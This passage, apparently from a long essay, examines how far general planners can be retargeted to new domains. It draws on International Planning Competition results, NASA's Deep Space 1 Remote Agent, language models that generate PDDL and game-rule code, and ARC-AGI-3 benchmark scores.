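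The 2023 competition included a similar test. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, report that the organisers ran LAMA, the 2011 winner, as a baseline on seven domains, all new to the competition. LAMA combines FF's heuristic with landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in any plan. No entrant beat LAMA in the track scored on speed, and only three did in the track scored on plan length. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, still used LAMA as the reference planner when they gave language models the same kind of domain and task files and asked them for plans.

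Tuning is unlikely to explain LAMA's result, because its developers could not have fitted it to seven domains that entered the competition twelve years later, including a Rubik's cube and the layout of quantum circuits. Someone supplied a new world model for each domain, and LAMA computed the rest of what it needed. LAMA and FF are both retargetable in the wide sense, which treats the world model as one of the inputs.

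### The results in 2023

The 2023 classical track attracted 65 entries from 23 teams. Each team submitted its code, which the organisers ran on the seven domains. Entrants saw results from test runs on some of the competition tasks to help them fix bugs. The organisers read each fix to make sure it did not tune the planner to those tasks. For the 2026 numeric tracks, which involve planning with quantities such as fuel, the International Planning Competition kept the domains and problems secret until the evaluation.

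In the optimal track, a planner scores a point for each task in which it finds an optimal plan within 30 minutes. The winner, Ragnarok, scored 77. Every domain had the same number of tasks, which must have been at least 17 because Ragnarok solved that many in one domain, so 77 was at most 65 per cent of the total. Ragnarok came first or tied for first in four domains and was one task short of the best in each of the others.

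The satisficing track accepts any plan but scores lower-cost plans higher. The score for a task is the cost of a good reference plan divided by the cost of the planner's plan. The table shows the scores of the joint winner, Scorpion Maidu, alongside those of LAMA and two lower-ranked planners.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | LAMA | Approximate Novelty | Hapori-epsdt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding (a simplified protein) | 6.8 | 9.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
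| Labyrinth | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Quantum circuit layout | 19.6 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| Recharging robots | 13.9 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Ricochet robots | 11.4 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| Rubik's cube | 14.2 | 12.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Slitherlink (a logic puzzle) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 71.9 | 68.8 | 55.6 | 33.6 |

The highest possible total was at least 140, so the winners scored only about half. Scorpion Maidu solved nothing in Labyrinth, a board game in which the maze changes as the robot moves through it. Hapori-epsdt, which finished near the bottom overall, did best there. So a general planner can accept every domain and still fail to solve any problems in one of them. The organisers asked people not to treat the winners as the state of the art and the other entries as obsolete, because seven domains cannot represent all possible tasks.

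Heuristics can also fail to help. As a second baseline in the optimal track, the organisers ran a blind search, which doesn't estimate the distance to the goal, and it solved 50 tasks. The other baseline used LM-cut, an estimate that also comes from ignoring delete effects, and solved 34. Eight tasks of that 16-task difference came from the Rubik's cube domain, where LM-cut solved none. That domain relies on effects that occur only under certain conditions, which 11 of the track's 22 entrants also supported poorly or not at all. A domain change can therefore require a change to the engine even when the standard language can express the new domain.

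General planners are more limited outside classical planning. The 2023 track for tasks with chance events and continuous quantities covered eight new domains, from heating systems to drones. Taitler and colleagues report that 29 competitors registered, four qualified and only one made a final submission that the organisers could evaluate. They list the lack of adjustments for each domain as one of the main difficulties.

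### Who wrote the models

The competition makes planners look easier to retarget than they are, because entrants are given the world models. In 2023, people outside the organising committee wrote and submitted four of the seven domains. Irfansha Shaik and Jaco van de Pol of Aarhus University wrote the one for quantum circuits and won a prize for it. Four researchers from South Carolina and Basel wrote the Rubik's cube domain. The other three were adapted from competitions in answer set programming, another field in which people describe a problem in logic and leave a general program to solve it, so somebody had already formalized those problems.

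Some of the modellers also built planners. Daniel Gnad and Álvaro Torralba submitted the domain about recharging robots and were on the team behind DecStar, which won the prize for speed. This overlap is unlikely to have decided the result, since four other planners scored higher than DecStar in that domain.

Competition models also cannot be wrong, an advantage few other models share. The 1998 release of PDDL came with a program that checks whether a plan achieves its goal according to the domain file, and a plan that passes counts as a solution. If the file for a delivery domain left out fuel, a plan that would strand a real van could still pass. This matters little for a Rubik's cube, whose rules are exact and well known, but much more for a real installation such as a spacecraft. The competition measures how well planners use a model, not how much effort it takes to get the model right.

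### Wording and order

In the 2023 competition, planners often performed differently on two files with the same meaning, so the world model was not purely an input. The organisers had encouraged features that make domains easier to write, such as "or", "for all" and goals that require something to be false. For planners that could not handle these, they supplied an automatic translation into simpler PDDL. They ran every planner on both versions and kept the better score. Planners often did better on the translation, even when they supported the original. The most striking case was Slitherlink, where very few planners solved any task in the original version, but many more did once the translation had removed the negative goals.

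Even the order of the lines in a problem's description can affect whether a planner solves it. In *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (2011, first published in 2002), Howe and Dahlman took 410 problems from the 2000 competition and made ten variants of each by shuffling the action templates and the preconditions inside them. A person would regard all the variants as the same problem. They ran 13 versions of seven planners, and every version was affected. The least sensitive solved some orderings but not others in 3 per cent of the problems, and the most sensitive did so in 41 per cent. This can happen when a planner finds two actions equally promising and takes whichever comes first, which can change the rest of the search.

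Mauro Vallati and colleagues later exploited this weakness with a program that searches for the order of a domain model's elements that best suits a given planner. Their method doesn't change the model's meaning, but it makes the best version of the file depend on the planner, which the designers of PDDL had hoped to avoid. As with the slow hand-written models that Shah and colleagues described, an author can write a valid model without knowing the planner, but may need to know it to write a fast one.

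Howe and Dahlman also found that a planner's ranking depends on which domains are in the test. They drew ten random sets of domains and ranked the 13 versions on each by the number of problems solved. With five domains per set, one planner beat the other all ten times in only 27 per cent of pairs. With 30 domains per set, this rose to 56 per cent.

The developers' choice of domains had a similar effect. Howe and Dahlman asked developers which domains they had used while building their planners. Of the nine planners that could be checked, eight did significantly better on those domains. One solved 85 per cent of the problems from its development domains and 26 per cent of the rest, excluding problems on which it ran out of time. The developers' lists were short and probably incomplete, so the exact figures are uncertain. Logistics, a domain about deliveries, appeared in 11 of the 12 papers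 on classical planning at the field's main conference in 2000. A planner that its developers have tested on deliveries for years may seem general partly because so many benchmarks involve deliveries.

Engines at least do not depend on what a domain's words mean. For the 1998 competition, McDermott disguised logistics problems by giving the objects and actions meaningless names. A person might not recognize a truck under another name, but a planner such as FF does the same calculation whatever the names are. The reverse happened with GPS's two river puzzles.

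### Engines that adapt to the domain

Since no single method works well everywhere, many planners now combine several; these are called portfolios. A portfolio either divides the available time among its component planners or selects those that seem to suit the task. Of the 65 entries in 2023, 25 were self-described portfolios, including Ragnarok, Scorpion Maidu and Levitron. Ragnarok combines four kinds of search with various heuristics. Users still get one fixed program that accepts any domain, but its generality comes partly from specialized planners that its developers had to choose in advance.

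The benefit of choosing the best planner for each domain varies. In the 2023 track for hierarchical planning, where the domain file also describes how to break large tasks into smaller ones, Taitler and colleagues considered a hypothetical planner that always used the best entrant for each domain. It would have solved 590 tasks in the domains with fully ordered subtasks, while the best single entrant overall solved 545.

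A developer can also build knowledge of particular domains into the engine. Lequen and colleagues left the SGPlan family out of their museum because the version entered in 2008 relied on such knowledge, which they confirmed by reading its source code. They considered this unfair, since the competition is supposed to test what an engine can do with the domain file alone. Tests can also overstate retargetability, because a program that recognizes a domain and switches to a method written for it will look general as long as the tests stay within the domains its developer expected.

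In the competition's learning track, programs learn such knowledge from training tasks. In 2023 each entrant received about 100 easy tasks from a domain and had up to 24 hours of computing time to learn from them. It was then tested on 90 new tasks from the same domain, many of them much harder. The winner, GOFAI, learns which actions are likely to appear in a plan so that it can ignore many of the others. It then searches using settings that an automatic tuner has chosen. For a new domain, people write only the model and the training tasks.

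GOFAI scored 508.5 out of a possible 900 over ten domains. LAMA, which did no learning, scored 517.6, and Fast Downward Stone Soup, a general portfolio, scored 574.1. The effect of learning differed greatly between domains. GOFAI scored 34.4 to LAMA's 12.0 in Floortile, but 74.0 to LAMA's 87.3 in Satellite. The comparison may favor the general planners, though, because all ten domains came from earlier competitions, and planner developers had been testing their programs on some of them for more than twenty years.

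## Deep Space 1: the labour of modelling a real spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA's engineers let a planner run Deep Space 1, a probe that was testing new technology on its way to an asteroid. In a planning competition, a plan is correct if it works according to the domain file, but these plans also had to work on a real spacecraft. The planner was part of the Remote Agent, a system that controlled the probe for 29 hours and, after a breakdown, for another six. Its developers published their bug counts, test methods and total costs, which show much of what it took to fit a general planner to a real machine.

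Spacecraft operators normally send up a timed list of commands, but they could give the Remote Agent goals instead, such as spending an hour a day working out the probe's orbit or running its ion engine for up to 12 hours. The case for this was partly economic. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) points out that NASA's explorers are one of a kind, so programmers must work out afresh how the parts of each one affect one another. Even diagnosing a failed thruster involves the thrusters, the attitude controller, the star tracker, the valve electronics and the device that passes messages between them. The paper proposes that people describe the components and leave the reasoning about interactions to general software. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) says that future missions could use the reasoning engines "as-is", but that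 each would need new domain models.

### Three engines and three models

The Remote Agent had three main parts, each with its own engine and its own model of the probe.

| Engine | Job | What people wrote for Deep Space 1 | Problem reports, 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and scheduler | Turn goals into a timetable of tasks | 18 state variables, 42 types of activity or state, rules for guiding the search | 233 |
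| Executive | Break tasks into commands and see that they succeed | Procedures for each kind of task | 100 |
| Livingstone | Diagnose faults and suggest repairs | 57 components of 12 kinds | 85 |

To work out its orbit, for example, the probe had to photograph asteroids. The planner got a list of suitable asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added the turns needed to point the camera. The executive then sent the commands for each picture and made sure that the camera stayed on. Livingstone compared the sensor readings with those its model predicted. If a switch did not respond, Livingstone searched for the most likely explanation and the easiest remedy, such as repeating the command. If no remedy worked, the executive put the probe on standby and requested a new plan.

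In STRIPS, a fact stays true until an action deletes it. A spacecraft, however, may have to act to keep a fact true. For example, it keeps pointing at an asteroid only while its control system holds it there. The planner described in *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000) therefore makes no distinction between actions and states. "Pointing at A" and "turning from A to B" are both entries on a timeline for the spacecraft's orientation. A complete plan leaves no gaps in the timeline, and the model specifies what must come before, after or during each entry. For instance, the engine must be on standby immediately before and after thrusting, and the spacecraft must point in a constant direction while it thrusts, which uses 2,416 watts. The modeller has to specify some of what the STRIPS rule would have supplied, but can describe activities that overlap and take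 different lengths of time.

The planner's model contained 48 constraints of this kind, more than half of them for the camera and the propulsion system. It also had a timeline for planning, because making a plan took between 50 and 90 minutes on the probe's slow processor and each plan had to reserve time for making the next one.

The modellers built Livingstone's model from reusable descriptions, much like PDDL's action templates. One description of a switch served for all 12 switches. They also left out any detail that would not affect the remedy. A switch can stick because its driver has failed or because too much current has welded it shut, but the model represents both faults simply as a stuck switch. Most components had a mode called "unknown", which is compatible with any behaviour that the other modes cannot explain. This is a practical response to the qualification problem. If a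 potato in the tail pipe stopped a car, Livingstone could have used a similar model to infer that something was wrong with the engine, even if the model did not include potatoes, but it could not have inferred that the potato should be removed.

The specialists in each engine wrote that engine's model of the whole probe. Bernard and colleagues thought this sensible for a first attempt, but it spread knowledge of each subsystem across several people. Anyone who wanted to know how the Remote Agent controlled the camera had to talk to three people. *A Unified Approach to Model-Based Planning and Execution*, by Muscettola, Dorais and colleagues, describes this as a general problem with autonomous software. Modules often encode the same requirement in different forms, and the discrepancies are hard to track, which raises costs and makes the system less reliable.

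### Guiding the search by hand

The planner's search engine could not produce the plans for the flight without further help. Its developers had to write rules for which gap in an unfinished plan to deal with first and which remedies to try. For example, the camera can be ready only after it has been turning on. Under the rule for this case, the engine first tried to add a "turning on" entry as early as possible. If that failed, it looked for an existing entry that would do. As a last resort, it could assume that the camera had been turned on before the plan began.

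With such rules, the planner explored 649 steps to build a plan with 154 entries, and 64 per cent of those steps were necessary. Jónsson and colleagues call writing the rules "a significant engineering effort" and compare them to assembly language, a laborious notation close to a processor's own instructions. FF, a planner from about the same time, computed its guidance from the domain file, but it did so for tasks without durations or simultaneous activities.

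The developers did not manage to keep the rules separate from the model. They had wanted spacecraft engineers to describe what was possible and others to decide what was desirable. But some logically correct descriptions forced the engine to search at length for simple facts, so the developers added variables to the model to steer the search. The rules could also access only one part of a plan at a time and could not add up the total thrust, so the developers added another timeline to the model as a running counter.

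As a result, a new spacecraft would need new search rules as well as a new model. Bernard and colleagues list three tasks for a mission using the planner: learning all the spacecraft's operating rules, encoding them, and designing the search guidance. GPS's users did much the same work when they wrote a table of connections for each task environment.

New goals could also make planning harder, even for the same spacecraft. The team had prepared a six-day test with about four days of thrust. In March 1999, two months before the flight, the mission's managers limited the thrust to 12 hours and told the team not to switch off the camera. The team shortened the test to two days, which removed the spare time between activities. That spare time had allowed the planner to fit in new tasks without revising earlier choices. Without it, the planner had to backtrack, and in some situations it ran out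 of time before finding a plan.

The two-day test is a partial counterexample to Wentworth's view that heuristics depend mainly on the environment, because the probe obeyed the same physics as before but the heuristics guided the planner less well. But the new schedule caused only some of the planner's late problems. The testers had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour.

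### Testing and late changes

About 45 per cent of the planner's 233 problem reports concerned its model, and fewer than 10 per cent concerned its engine. Yet Bernard and colleagues say that the models needed little tuning, and that for a year and a half after April 1997 the team changed the planner's model only to make the search more efficient. Both can be true because the team's knowledge of the probe was fairly stable, but the model also had to help the engine find plans in time, and that part needed repeated work.

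Testing took four engineers working half-time for six months, about one person-year. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* that the planner had billions of possible inputs and outputs, and that it was unclear how to measure what a set of tests covered or even how to decide whether a plan was correct. Most tests ran on simulators, and Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team used them to find and fix more than 800 bugs in six months. One of the most realistic test systems allowed only ten tests in four weeks.

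This meant that a correction of a few lines could require weeks of testing. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every correction to the software. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten, because an untested correction could be more dangerous than a known bug. In some cases the team left a fault in the model and made an operating rule to avoid the situation in which it mattered.

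For the two-day test, the team chose a schedule that avoided combinations of constraints the planner handled badly. They then checked whether the planner could make a new plan if a fault interrupted the old one. A fault could occur at any of the 172,800 seconds in the test, so they identified 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change and tested 88 starting times around them. The tests revealed two more bugs and indicated that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes in the two days. The team accepted this risk and prepared a procedure for continuing the experiment if the planner failed.

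### The flight

The experiment began on the morning of 17 May. The team soon became alarmed because the planner was searching in a different order than it had on the ground. The order had changed because the probe's file of target asteroids differed from the one used in the rehearsal, which gave the planner slightly different goals without anyone on the team realizing. The planner still produced a correct plan, and it later made a new one when the team simulated a camera switch that was stuck on.

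At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine on schedule. The probe was healthy, but the plan had stopped. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, because the executive's code lacked a safeguard against interference between them. The bug appeared only if the processes ran in an unlucky order. Nicola Muscettola, one of the planner's developers, told the journalist McHale that the bug had never occurred in about 3,000 runs on Earth.

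The fault was therefore in the executive's code, not in the planner or any model of the spacecraft. Bernard and colleagues count the executive among the reusable engines, and concluded that they had concentrated too much on testing the models. Reusing an engine unchanged can carry such a bug into later missions, although the work of checking the engine thoroughly can also be shared between missions.

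The team wrote a correction, but the mission's managers considered it too risky to send without more testing. They instead accepted a new six-hour test, which the team had designed, set up and tried out overnight in about ten hours. It ran on 21 May with three simulated failures. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, so the software's estimate of that state was wrong. The error did no harm, and the experiment met all its remaining objectives.

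### The cost of a model

The Remote Agent cost $8 million between May 1995 and June 1999. Bernard and colleagues give no separate figure for writing the models, and the total also covers building the engines, fitting the software to the probe's computer and testing it.

The project's history doesn't show how much work retargeting alone took. The first $500,000 paid for a prototype that controlled a simulated spacecraft based on Cassini, NASA's Saturn probe. When the team moved from that domain to Deep Space 1, they also developed the engines further, greatly speeding up Livingstone and designing a search engine for the planner. After the flight, developers began to rewrite all three engines in other programming languages, so even the reusable parts needed more work. A successor to the planner later became part of MAPGEN, which operators on Earth used to plan the daily activities of the Mars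 rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

Bernard and colleagues wanted spacecraft engineers to write future models themselves, with simpler languages and better tools, because getting knowledge from experts was a bottleneck. Two decades later, modelling was still specialist work. In *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models* (2021), Vallati and McCluskey wrote that people build planning models in a mainly ad hoc way and that what makes a model good is poorly understood. No one can directly measure how well a model matches the world, which is the obvious standard. Vallati and McCluskey added that once experts have checked a model, someone usually reformulates it to make planning faster, which tends to make it harder for people to read.

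Someone who regards planners as retargetable can reply that each application needs this work only once. The Remote Agent's model of Deep Space 1 covered the original tests, the two-day version and the six-hour test. Pandu Nayak, another developer, told McHale that without onboard planning, people on the ground would have needed days to produce the new plan. Ten hours for a new set of goals is very little compared with four years of development.

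The reply is right about the goals the team set, but the team had fitted the model to those goals. The model covered only the subsystems and faults that the experiment needed during the quiet cruise between planets. A close asteroid flyby would have required more modelling. Even setting goals within these limits was a "black art" that only one or two members of the team had mastered. Deep Space 1 flew with the model for only 35 hours.

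## Language models that write the world model for each task

To model Deep Space 1, people had to find out how the probe behaved, describe it in a formal language and check the description. Language models can now do most of the writing and some of the research. This could make a domain change much less work, although the rewriting share stays the same because a domain file is just as long whoever writes it. The amount of work saved depends on how often the language model's description is wrong and who has to find the errors.

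### Learning actions from recorded plans

Researchers were trying to do without the expert long before language models. ARMS, a program that Qiang Yang and colleagues described in 2007, learns from example plans, the domain's predicates and some information about the states at the start and end of each plan. It searches for the preconditions and effects that best account for all the plans together. LOCM, by Stephen Cresswell, Lee McCluskey and Margaret West, needs only the actions in each plan and the objects they involve. From delivery records, it could infer that a parcel alternates between two conditions, because nobody loads the same parcel twice without unloading it in between. It would not name either condition. It also would not learn which places have roads between them, because no action changes the roads.

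SAM, the method in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021), needs the complete state before and after every action, but comes with a guarantee. It starts by treating every fact as a possible precondition and a possible effect of every action, and then applies simple rules to the recordings:

- A fact that was false before a successful action is not a precondition of it.
- A fact that was false after the action is not an effect of it.
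- A fact that was false before the action and true after it is an effect.

SAM keeps every precondition that the recordings do not rule out. If the recordings are complete and accurate, any plan that works in the learned model will also work in the real domain. However, the planner may fail to find a plan when one exists. For example, if every recorded drive of the delivery van began with a full tank, SAM would make a full tank a precondition of driving. In the learned model, the van could drive from the depot to the shop but not on to the house, because its tank would no longer be full, even though it would have enough fuel. A single recording of a drive that began with a half-full tank would remove this precondition.

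The guarantee covers only the facts that someone chose to record. If the records left out fuel, the learned model would too, and the van could again run out at the shop.

### From a description to a plan

A language model can write a model of a van without any recordings, because its training text covers vans, kitchens and most other things that people write about. An early study of this approach, by Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, set out a procedure that later work has mostly varied:

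1. A person describes the domain and each action in English.
2. The language model writes the actions in PDDL one at a time, inventing predicates as it needs them and defining each in English. It then goes through all the actions again with the full list of predicates, because a predicate invented for one action may matter to an earlier one.
3. A validator checks the syntax, and the language model corrects any errors it reports.
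4. The language model translates the PDDL back into English. A person points out factual mistakes, and the language model edits the file.
5. The language model translates the user's goal into PDDL, and an ordinary planner searches for a plan.

Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write world models for a household robot and two domains from the planning literature, deliveries and tyre changing. Graduate students who knew PDDL marked the errors.

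| Domain | Actions | Parameters, preconditions and effects in the corrected model | Errors by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 |

Three of the 59 errors were in the syntax. The other 56 were factual, and correcting them took 59 messages in plain English, such as one explaining that the robot can't pick up an item after mashing it. GPT-3.5, the previous generation, made more than 350 errors and could not correct them all.

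The planner Fast Downward then used the two corrected models, one for household tasks and one for deliveries, on 48 planning problems. It found valid plans for 95 per cent of the household tasks and all the deliveries, and failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal. GPT-4 planning by itself solved 15 per cent of the household tasks and none of the deliveries. Up to eight rounds of feedback from a plan validator raised these figures to 48 and 33 per cent. In 2023, having a language model write the world model and leaving the search to a planner clearly worked better than having the language model plan. Language models have since become much better at planning.

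GPT-4 made 2.4 errors per action in the household domain and 0.3 in the other two. The household domain may have been harder, because its robot had only one arm and strict physical limits. GPT-4 had also probably seen files like those for the other two domains. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, tested for this by giving GPT-4 the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of existing domain files and asking it to complete them. For the domains in two earlier studies, including this one, the overlap with the originals averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a new collection of their own, it averaged 0.04. GPT-4 may therefore have written some domain files partly from memory, which would make modelling a new task look easier than it is.

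A language model can also partly address the qualification problem by supplying common-sense conditions that nobody wrote down. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4 only minimal descriptions of the household actions, it proposed sensible preconditions and effects, with about 45 errors by a looser standard. But it left out the condition that nothing be stacked on top of an object the robot is to pick up, even though it had already defined a predicate for stacking. This obstacle is common knowledge, and GPT-4 could presumably have explained it if asked.

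Some instructions could not be expressed in the finished model. A user might ask the robot to heat a potato before mashing it, but the predicates described only states, not the order of events. A classical planner would have needed new state variables to follow such an instruction, which is a small change to the domain. GPT-4's own plans always followed the requested order, but many could not be carried out. The planner's plans also sometimes included odd actions that the model allowed, such as putting a knife on the toaster.

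### Files that parse, match and work

A generated domain file can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a language model writes a delivery domain that differs from the original in one of the following three ways. All three versions are valid PDDL.

| Difference from the original | Same meaning? | Plan for taking the parcel to the house |
|---|---|---|
| The predicate "in" is called "aboard" | Yes | Works |
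| Loading a parcel does not remove it from the shop | No | Works |
| Unloading at a place does not require the van to be there | No | Fails, because the plan "unloads" at the house while the van is at the shop |

The second mistake has no effect on this goal. If someone later asks the planner to clear the shop of parcels, it will report that this is impossible. A model can therefore pass a test with a few goals and still fail on others, which is a serious weakness if the model is meant to be reused with new goals.

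Hu and colleagues compared generated files with the originals. They reduced 1,801 PDDL files from competitions and public collections to 103 domains, and had people describe each one in English. The descriptions listed the predicates and actions but deliberately left out most of the preconditions and effects, so the language models had to infer them. Of the 16 models they tested, DeepSeek-R1 did best:

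| Measure | First attempt | After up to three corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Files that parse | 72.3% | 89.1% |
| Match with the original preconditions | 57.6 | 65.0 |
| Match with the original effects | 58.8 | 67.3 |

The last two rows are F1 scores, which combine the share of generated conditions that are correct with the share of correct conditions that the model included. The scores appear to count a file that does not parse as zero. If so, the average precondition score among the files that did parse fell from about 80 to 73. The validator's messages helped more files parse, but the additional files were less accurate than the rest.

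A manual check of the files that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for 101 domains, given two worked examples, shows the gap even more clearly. Twelve files did not parse, 65 parsed but differed from the intended domain, and 24 were correct. Across those files, the checkers recorded 91 differences. Fifty-three were missing or wrong preconditions and effects, in almost equal numbers, 16 were unnecessary conditions, and 13 contradicted the description. The other nine did not change the meaning, so 24 slightly understates the number of correct files.

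Missing conditions are hard to find because the file looks complete without them. Hu and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether generated domains contained errors of meaning, and it was right 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When the English description stated the preconditions and effects explicitly, Claude's scores for both rose from about 45 to 65. But a person who writes such a description has already decided what each action requires and changes, so the language model only has to translate it.

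These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the best current models go wrong. The difficulty of checking is less likely to disappear, because a validator can compare a file with the rules of PDDL but not with the world. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a method that uses other kinds of feedback. It gives the language model sample problems, plans that solve them, and landmarks like those that LAMA uses. If a known plan fails in the generated domain, the domain contains an error. For a domain that nobody has modelled, though, the plans would have to come from people or recordings, and landmarks would be hard to obtain because they usually come from analysing an existing domain model.

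*PDDLCoder* (2026) tests whether the resulting plans work. Its benchmark covers 23 domains, with descriptions that give the setting and the names of the actions but no predicates, so the language model must also decide which facts to track. Two good domain files may therefore have little text in common. The benchmark runs the plans in a simulator of the original domain rather than comparing the files with the original. This is the right test for someone who needs a plan that works, although a file can pass it with errors that only another goal would expose.

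### Games written as program code

PDDL is awkward for games with dice, hidden cards or an opponent, but an ordinary programming language can describe them. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the rules of ten games in Python. They gave it the rules in English and recordings of five games between players who moved at random. For each recorded move, an automatic test checked whether the program produced the correct new position, legal moves and score. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and revised the code, up to 500 times.

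A standard algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, then used the program to choose moves. It plays out many possible continuations from the current position, tries the moves that have done well so far more often, and picks a move based on the results. The researchers allowed it 1,000 simulations per move. For games with hidden information, Gemini also wrote a function that uses what has happened so far to guess what the player can't see, such as the opponent's cards.

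All the games used the same search engine, except that those with hidden information used a different version of it. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions such an engine needs from the program, which give the next state, the legal actions, the player whose turn it is, the rewards and what each player can observe. The rewards function sets the goal, so a programmer would only have to reverse the rewards to play a version of tic-tac-toe in which three in a row loses. A PDDL planner also separates the goal from the rules, but here both are in the same file.

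Lehrach and colleagues created four of the games themselves, so their code could not have been in Gemini's training data. The opponent in the table below is Gemini choosing its own moves. Each total covers 200 games, and each player went first in half of them. A player who tried an illegal move forfeited the game.

| Game | Average calls to Gemini to write the code | Wins by the search | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Losses |
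|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Connect four | 2.0 | 200 | 3 | 0 |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 2.4 | 182 | 0 | 17 |
| Generalized chess (new) | 5.2 | 200 | 189 | 0 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 6.0 | 166 | 16 | 26 |
| Hand of war (new, hidden information) | 144.0 | 68 | 16 | 118 |

The low number of calls is the most important result here. Two to five were enough for four of the five games without hidden information, including two new games. The victories in backgammon and chess are less impressive because Gemini mostly lost by trying illegal moves. Those victories show that writing down the rules helps a player follow them. Connect four and generalized tic-tac-toe are better evidence for the value of search, because nearly all of those games ended normally.

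The search also did better than Gemini in a bargaining game, and about as well or better in a simple form of poker. The approach failed on gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring phase. Gemini used all 500 calls, but the resulting code predicted only about three-quarters of the test moves correctly. The search using this code still beat Gemini, which forfeited 199 of their 200 games. With the same code, the search forfeited 94 per cent of its games against a player whose search used the game's real code.

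Besides the rules, Gemini wrote several heuristics, functions that estimate how good a position is, and the researchers chose among them by running tournaments inside the generated model. The heuristics improved play in only two of the ten games. In the others, playing out random continuations worked just as well, so a new domain did not always need a new heuristic. The researchers also used the generated code to train neural networks that choose moves without looking ahead. After 10 million practice steps, these networks mostly lost to the tree search in games without hidden information, but they showed that different engines can use the same model.

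The count of calls leaves out the work needed to obtain the recordings of random play. The recordings came from working programs for the games, and the researchers first had to create those programs for the four new games. An agent facing an unfamiliar website or machine could collect recordings directly from it, but might break something by acting at random.

### Rare rules

A program can predict nearly every recorded move and still be a poor guide to play. In backgammon, the generated code was correct on 99.93 per cent of the test moves. Lehrach and colleagues describe their player as about as good as one that searches with the real code, but their detailed results show that it won only 15 of 200 backgammon games against that opponent. A rare error in the generated rules could have caused this, but the scores alone are not enough to show that it did.

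*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the experiment with tic-tac-toe and connect four, and again found that search with generated code beat the language model playing directly. It also tested rules that seldom apply, and concluded that accuracy on random games is not a sufficient test of a world model. Random players may rarely reach the positions where such a rule matters, while good players may reach them often.

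A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a rule affects one move in 10,000 in random play, and treat the moves as independent. Five recorded games of 40 moves each would miss the rule with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

Even a test on 10,000 moves would miss the error 37 per cent of the time. The search engine makes such an error more harmful because it favours any move that wins according to the code, including moves that win only because the code is wrong. Recording games between strong players would help, but strong play may already require a good model. If the written rules mention the rare case, a language model can include it in the code without seeing it happen. The greatest danger is from rules that appear in neither the text nor the recordings.

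### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In the experiments so far, a person supplied a description of the task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general intelligence for AI, designed a benchmark that provides no description. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to discover both by acting. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

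The designers wanted every game to be a new domain. To check this, they used a test resembling a rewriting share, which asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. A solver written for one game is therefore unlikely to be much use in the next.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. For a level that takes a typical successful person *h* actions and the AI system *a* actions, the score is

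(h/a)²,

up to a cap slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. People could help a model by writing software for it, but the gains did not reliably carry over between games. With software from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

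ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from six months later. The table gives scores on 55 games that the models' developers had not seen. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are also from ARC Prize, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
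| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

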